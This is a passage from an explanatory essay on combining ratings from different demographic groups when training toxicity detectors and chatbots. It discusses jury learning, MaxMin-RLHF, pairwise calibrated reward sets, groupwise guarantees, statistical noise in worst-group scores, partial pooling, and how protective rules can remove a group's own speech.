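One seat, which is close to the group's share of the pool, gives 0.75. Six seats give 2.0, so the developer can decide the outcome by allocating seats. The advantage over an ordinary detector is that the allocation is explicit. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing it so that others can object. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. The developer can also vary the allocation by subject, for example by giving women more seats for comments about women.

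An ordinary detector's predictions for Black raters were off by an average of 1.12 points on the five-point scale. Jury learning reduced this error to 0.65, and the error for all raters from 0.90 to 0.61. A version given only each rater's group memberships had an error of 0.81. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which fits the earlier evidence that identity only weakly predicts a person's ratings.

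The researchers also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, non-White people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share in the original data. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from an ordinary detector's, mostly on comments that were more divisive than usual. The comparison changed both the model and the juries, so some of these differences may be due to the better model. The researchers also had no independent evidence of harm, so they could not tell which decisions were right.

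A simulated jury's decisions are only as good as the choice of jurors, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist detector. They also worry that companies could blame the jury for unpopular decisions. Unlike real jurors, simulated ones can't hear evidence or discuss it.

### Training a chatbot for several groups

Ratings from several groups can also train a chatbot directly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first tested a single reward model trained on ratings from two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 in place of human raters.

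| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |

When the minority made up about 9% of the raters, the reward model predicted its choices worse than a coin toss would.

Their alternative learns a reward model for each group without knowing who belongs to which. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains the models on their assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot to maximise

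(lowest average reward in any group) − λ × (drift from the starting model)

At each step, the program finds the worst-off group and changes the chatbot in that group's favour. This is the worst-off rule from the 10% example, applied to rewards instead of harm scores.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the trained chatbots with the original model on 50 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. Their chatbot won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. However, their method used equal numbers of both groups, so a fairer comparison is with a chatbot whose single reward model was trained on an even mix, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 prompts, the difference between that chatbot and theirs could be due to chance.

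The developer also can't easily tell which group is worst off, because comparisons don't put different groups' rewards on a common scale. They would need another measure, such as severity scores. *MPO* (2025) also notes that balancing competing aims makes training unstable and that using several reward models is expensive.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to reproduce the whole spread of opinion. They train a set of reward models so that, for each pair of outputs, the weighted share of models that prefer A matches the share of raters who do. The error to minimise is

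average of (share of reward models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)²

The method needs several labels for each pair but no information about who gave them. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had lower error than any single model that always picks one side could achieve.

This measure penalises a developer very little for ignoring a small group. If 60% of raters prefer A, a single model that always prefers A has an error of 0.4² = 0.16. If 90% prefer A, the error is 0.01. If 2% of comparisons involve attacks on the group, ignoring the group's view of them adds 0.0002 to the average error. The paper also describes a way to remove reward models that disagree with most raters too often, which keeps out extreme views but could also remove those of an unusual minority.

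They suggest several uses for the finished set, including answering each request with a chatbot trained on a reward model drawn at random according to the weights. In the joke example, the chatbot could then tell the joke most of the time. Such proportional representation suits matters of taste better than serious harm, and the paper says that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on sensitive subjects.

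*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a guarantee to every group the developer names, even if the groups overlap. With enough data, no fixed way of answering would be much more popular with a group, on average, than the answers its members get. The possible error depends on how many comparisons come from the group, so giving a group with 10% of the raters as precise a guarantee as the whole pool takes ten times as many comparisons in total.

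In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best single choice for the worst-served group would have been worth 1.28 times as much to its members as what they got under a standard method, and 1.08 times as much as what they got under the new method. The improvement comes from giving different users different answers. This works for coffee but not for harm to people outside the conversation, because the neighbour accused of theft is no safer if the chatbot writes the accusation only for users who want it.

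There is some evidence that keeping disagreement in the data also makes a chatbot less toxic in general. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), which used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, keeping disagreement reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. This figure does not show which groups benefited.

### Noise in the worst-off group's score

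Taking the highest group score also exaggerates harm, because that score partly reflects which group happened to get strict raters. Suppose ten groups all have the same true average, five people from each rate an item, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. Each group's mean then has a standard error of 1.2/√5 = 0.54. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten means will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 0.8 points, too high.

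If every group's true average is 1.5, the highest group mean will be about 2.3, above the threshold of 2. The worst-off rule would flag this item about 86% of the time, although no group's true average reaches the threshold. Adding groups makes the error larger, and with the image study's 30 groups, the highest mean would exceed the true average by 1.1 points on average. To reduce that excess to 0.1 with ten groups, the developer would need about 340 raters in each.

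A cheaper remedy is partial pooling, which moves each group's mean towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the group has few raters:

pooled score = w × group mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of raters from the group, σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages. If groups rarely differ, τ is small and a high score from five raters is probably noise. With a τ of 0.3, w is 0.24, and the average excess of 0.8 points shrinks to 0.2.

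But partial pooling can also hide a real objection. In the 10% example, it would pull the small group's mean of 3.5 toward the overall mean of 0.8.

| Raters from the group | τ | w | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 2.8 |

With five raters and a τ of 0.3, the post passes. A developer could easily get such a low τ by estimating it from ordinary items, on which groups mostly agree. Estimating τ separately for items that concern the group would be better, because true differences are likely to be larger there. A high score from five people could also be a reason to ask more members of the group before deciding. With 50 raters, the same mean of 3.5 leads to action even if τ is 0.3.

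Gordon and colleagues describe a similar danger in jury learning. Their model predicts a person's ratings partly from those of similar people. When it has little data on a group, it may rely too much on ratings from people outside it, and its predictions may not reflect what is distinctive about the group's view. Gordon and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for each group.

### When protection removes a group's own speech

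A rule that acts on the highest group score gives every group a veto, including groups that an item doesn't harm. Suppose a gay man posts about his wedding. Gay raters score the post 0.2, most other people score it 0.3, and a group that disapproves of gay marriage scores it 3. The worst-off rule would remove the post to protect the group that disapproves. This risk is realistic because very religious raters in Kumar's survey had high odds of calling comments toxic in general. Narimanzadeh and colleagues also cite evidence that people's toxicity labels are associated with words about race and LGBTQ people, so some ordinary posts by racial minorities and LGBTQ people may get high harm scores whichever rule is used.

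Using only the targeted group's ratings would prevent this veto but not settle disagreements within the group. A reclaimed slur might amuse younger gay men and distress older ones who remember hearing it as a threat. If half of the gay men rating a gay man's joke score it 0.5 and half score it 4, the average is 2.25, and the developer removes the joke to protect gay men even though half of those raters saw little harm in it.

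The developer should also count the harm of removing a post. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving the joke up does 2.25 units of harm to the worst-affected group, and removing it does 3 units to the group that loses its way of speaking. A developer who chooses the action whose worst-affected group suffers least would then leave the joke up. Few rating tasks have raters score the harm of removal, though. A rater who sees only the post and a harm scale cannot report that removing it would be worse.

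### Harm that no rater noticed

If all the raters give a post 0.5, the mean, the majority verdict and the worst-off group's score all reflect that same low estimate. Weighting the raters differently can't change the average, because they all gave the same score. A simulated jury can't help either if it accurately predicts those raters' scores.

Unanimous mistakes are also hard to detect. If all the raters misjudge a post in the same way, methods that rely on disagreement will classify it as a clear case, and a developer who sends only divisive items to experts will never send it. This could happen with a post that contains a coded threat that nobody in the pool recognises, or with the accusation against the neighbour, who belongs to none of the groups the developer thought to name. Only evidence from outside the ratings, such as court records, could correct the score.
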